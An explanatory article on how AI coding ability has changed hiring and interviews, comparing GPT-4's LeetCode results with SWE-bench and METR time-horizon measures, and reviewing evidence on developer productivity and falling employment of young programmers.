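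The second reason persuaded Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, to drop coding interviews in October 2026. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) wrote that they had been a "weak but useful predictor" of success, but that Claude had since become better than people at such exercises and his most effective engineers did well regardless of their skill at them. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) noted that the change applied only to his team. Rieseberg had not settled on a replacement and was looking through applicants' portfolios for small prototypes. Anthropic's general guidance was still that candidates should not use Claude in live interviews unless the company said otherwise.

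Google planned to let candidates for junior and mid-level jobs on some American teams use its Gemini model in one interview round, starting in the second half of 2026. Shibu (2026), in *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, relayed the plan from a Business Insider story about an internal Google document, and a company spokesperson confirmed it. Candidates would study an existing codebase, find its bugs and make it run faster, and interviewers would grade how well they instruct the model and check its output. For people early in their careers, Google also planned to replace one traditional technical interview with open-ended engineering problems. Meta had begun a pilot of AI-assisted coding interviews in late 2025, and Shibu lists Canva, Shopify and Rippling among the other companies that allow AI tools.

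The trading firm Jane Street has changed its interviews more cautiously. *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, published in November 2026, explains that the firm began trying out new rounds for university candidates that summer. In these rounds, candidates write less code and do more software design and checking of existing code, and in some they use a language model. Most rounds are still traditional coding interviews without one. The firm's engineers use language models every day, but it believes it can recognize good instincts for building software without having candidates use them.

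Many employers have kept their tests and tightened supervision. TechSpot cites an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter. In the information sector, 62.5% of employers required applicants to take a formal skills test. About 70% had moved such tests to in-person or supervised sessions to prevent applicants from using AI.

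## 2023 to 2026: from interview questions to software jobs

An employer who gives a coding test expects that people who solve the problems will probably do the job well. Applying this expectation to GPT-4 assumes that the test predicts a language model's job performance as it does a person's. BigDATAwire relied on this assumption in March 2023 when it wrote that GPT-4 could in theory get a job as an entry-level developer. Bubeck had already cautioned against this reading.

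The premise can fail even if the test is a good one. Suppose 80% of the people who pass the test turn out to be good programmers. Nobody knows whether that rate also applies to a model until someone gives the model a programmer's work.

### The argument over professional exams

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor made this case against the exams in OpenAI's report, such as the US bar exam. They cited Emily Bender's point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots, meaning that the tests don't measure what they are supposed to. They added that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little on practical skills.

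The argument applies less strongly to LeetCode, because programmers do write short programs that have to work, while lawyers don't answer exam questions for a living. But LeetCode leaves out most of the rest of a programmer's job, such as reading other people's code and working out what a customer needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched". They pointed out that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 census, elevator operator. That is weak evidence about employment, because an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing. More usefully, they suggested studying professionals who use AI tools at work instead of comparing professionals with bots.

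Scott Guthrie of Microsoft reported that 40% of the code checked in by users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was AI-generated and unmodified. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that much business software consists of templates and routine logic that programmers usually copy and paste, so automating it might save very little time.

Others expected much more automation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from six years of progress. They calculated that if the trend continued and carried over to real work, then sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031 AI would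 be able to complete many software tasks that take a person a month.

Kwa and colleagues based their forecast on their own set of tasks, not on LeetCode. The LeetCode results were among many results in this debate, and there is little sign that they influenced the forecasts much. Someone who trusts the trend can agree that GPT-4's interview passes meant little and still expect a later model to do the job. The disagreement is mostly about whether the gap between how models do on tests and how they do at work closes as they improve.

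### GPT-4 on real software projects

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from 2,294 problems in 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, usually a bug report or feature request. The model receives the issue and the project's code, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The researchers then run the project's own tests. At least one test that used to fail must now pass, and features that already worked must still work.

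GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the issues, or about 30 of them. An earlier version of GPT-4 had solved 38% of Microsoft's LeetCode problems at the first attempt.

A LeetCode problem states everything the solver needs to know. On average, a SWE-bench issue is 195 words long and refers to a project with about 438,000 lines of code in 3,000 files. The human fixes changed only 33 lines on average, so the difficulty is in finding the right lines and knowing what else depends on them. For example, the documentation tool Sphinx formatted a heading wrongly when a setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained for the benchmark, edited the correct function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so the code failed a test with the setting off.

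GPT-4's score was low partly because of how the researchers ran the test. The model could not search the project or run any code, as an employee would. A separate program chose which files to show the models by matching words in the issue, and at one typical length limit, it missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the cases. Only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's edits were in a format that could be applied to the code.

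But GPT-4 still did badly when it had much less code to search. The researchers showed it the lines that the human fix had changed, with 15 lines of context on either side, and it resolved 3.4% of the issues. About half of its edits were usable this time, so roughly 7% of the usable ones worked.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than a good employer would set. Jimenez and colleagues read 11 solutions by SWE-Llama and Claude 2, an Anthropic model, and found that the models tended to write primitive code without using what the project already provided. Many of the human fixes improved the code's structure and prevented future problems.

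GPT-4's failure did not predict how well later models would perform. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in the best SWE-bench score from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

### How long a task could GPT-4 finish?

Kwa and colleagues work mainly at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks lasting from a second to many hours, then gave the same tasks to models. Their measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They estimate it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

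$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes.

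The horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 50 minutes, according to a review of the paper on emptysqua.re. Working back from these two models at the same rate gives a rough estimate of five to nine minutes for a model released in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out.

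GPT-4 could solve some LeetCode problems that take people much longer than that, but METR's tasks require a model to act, look at the result and decide what to do next. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program that does it. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of them it kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in eight it gave up too early, weaknesses that can't show up in a test where the model only submits one program to be marked.

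### Task lengths in 2026

By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models accurately. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In January, METR (2026) had already said that its expanded task set contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

METR's times come from people who are new to a project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over two days of an engineer's work. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to roughly one to three hours of work by someone who knew the code. METR's tasks also have clear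 goals that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and less definite standards. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the set, although they were improving on those about as fast as on the others.

Progress since GPT-4 may also have been less steady than the time horizons suggest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 probably started near the bottom of that two-to-30-minute range, so some of the rapid growth that followed was easier to achieve.

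### Do developers work faster with AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor had called for studies of professionals working with AI tools, and METR ran one, a randomized trial, in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and on those they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Willison, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, quotes the main result, that the developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* points out that they still believed AI had made them faster.

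The slowdown fits METR's finding about contractors and maintainers. If a model works like a capable newcomer, it is least useful to people who already know the code well. The result may not apply to developers starting on an unfamiliar project, and the models in the trial are now far out of date.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported that the data were unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. For example, if AI halves the time one developer needs and makes no difference to another, but the first refuses to join, the trial finds no benefit. METR thought developers were probably getting a bigger speedup in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in birchtree.me's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

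The controlled evidence is a year and a half old, and more is now hard to collect, partly because the tools have become so popular. Their popularity suggests that developers find them useful, but developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

### Fewer young developers

Using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed large declines among the youngest developers, modest declines among slightly older ones, and growth among the rest.

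This figure is easily confused with the newer 19% gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which covers every occupation with high exposure to AI, including customer service and accounting. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The more exposed group is therefore 19% smaller than it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

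Anthropic's own hiring has moved in the same direction. According to *A proposal* (2026), a blog post on how to hire junior engineers, Anthropic has said that juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of the engineers it hires since 2025. That could mean its junior hiring fell by almost three-quarters while senior hiring stayed the same, or that its senior hiring almost quadrupled while junior hiring stayed the same. The post suggests that companies in general avoid juniors partly because they no longer know how to interview for the job. It also gives examples of companies taking on more juniors, such as Shopify, which expanded its internship program from about 100 places a year to more than 1,000.

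Employment among programmers of all ages is still growing. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve Board economists, found that it has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. To account for troubles in particular industries, the economists calculated how many programmers there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. The slowdown remained, so something seems to have affected programmers specifically.

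Even if AI made every programmer more productive, programming employment could rise or fall, as Crane and Soto explain. If each programmer can do twice as much work, employers need only three-quarters as many programmers when demand for software rises by half, but one and a half times as many when demand triples.

### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates are one of the main rival explanations, because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers only from 17.9% to 17.8%. They admit that their sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

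Technology companies also slowed their hiring after the pandemic, and a tax change in 2022 stopped American companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. To address both points, the Stanford team removed technology firms and, separately, computer occupations from the data, and the gap among young workers remained. This is good evidence that the wider pattern is not just a slump in technology. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the fall among software developers, because the researchers excluded them.

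Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because the gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. AI could still be responsible, since it may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university, but anything else that made employers less keen on recent graduates could also explain this. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT.

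The best evidence that AI contributed to the declines in employment is that they were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. The effect of automation was largest for the youngest workers and shrank with age. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

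The timing suggests that AI was not the whole cause. With the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford lab says other factors probably caused the earlier ones. GPT-4 resolved only one or two in every hundred real software issues, so it was not doing a junior developer's job in 2023, although some managers may have hired fewer people because they expected AI to do that job soon.
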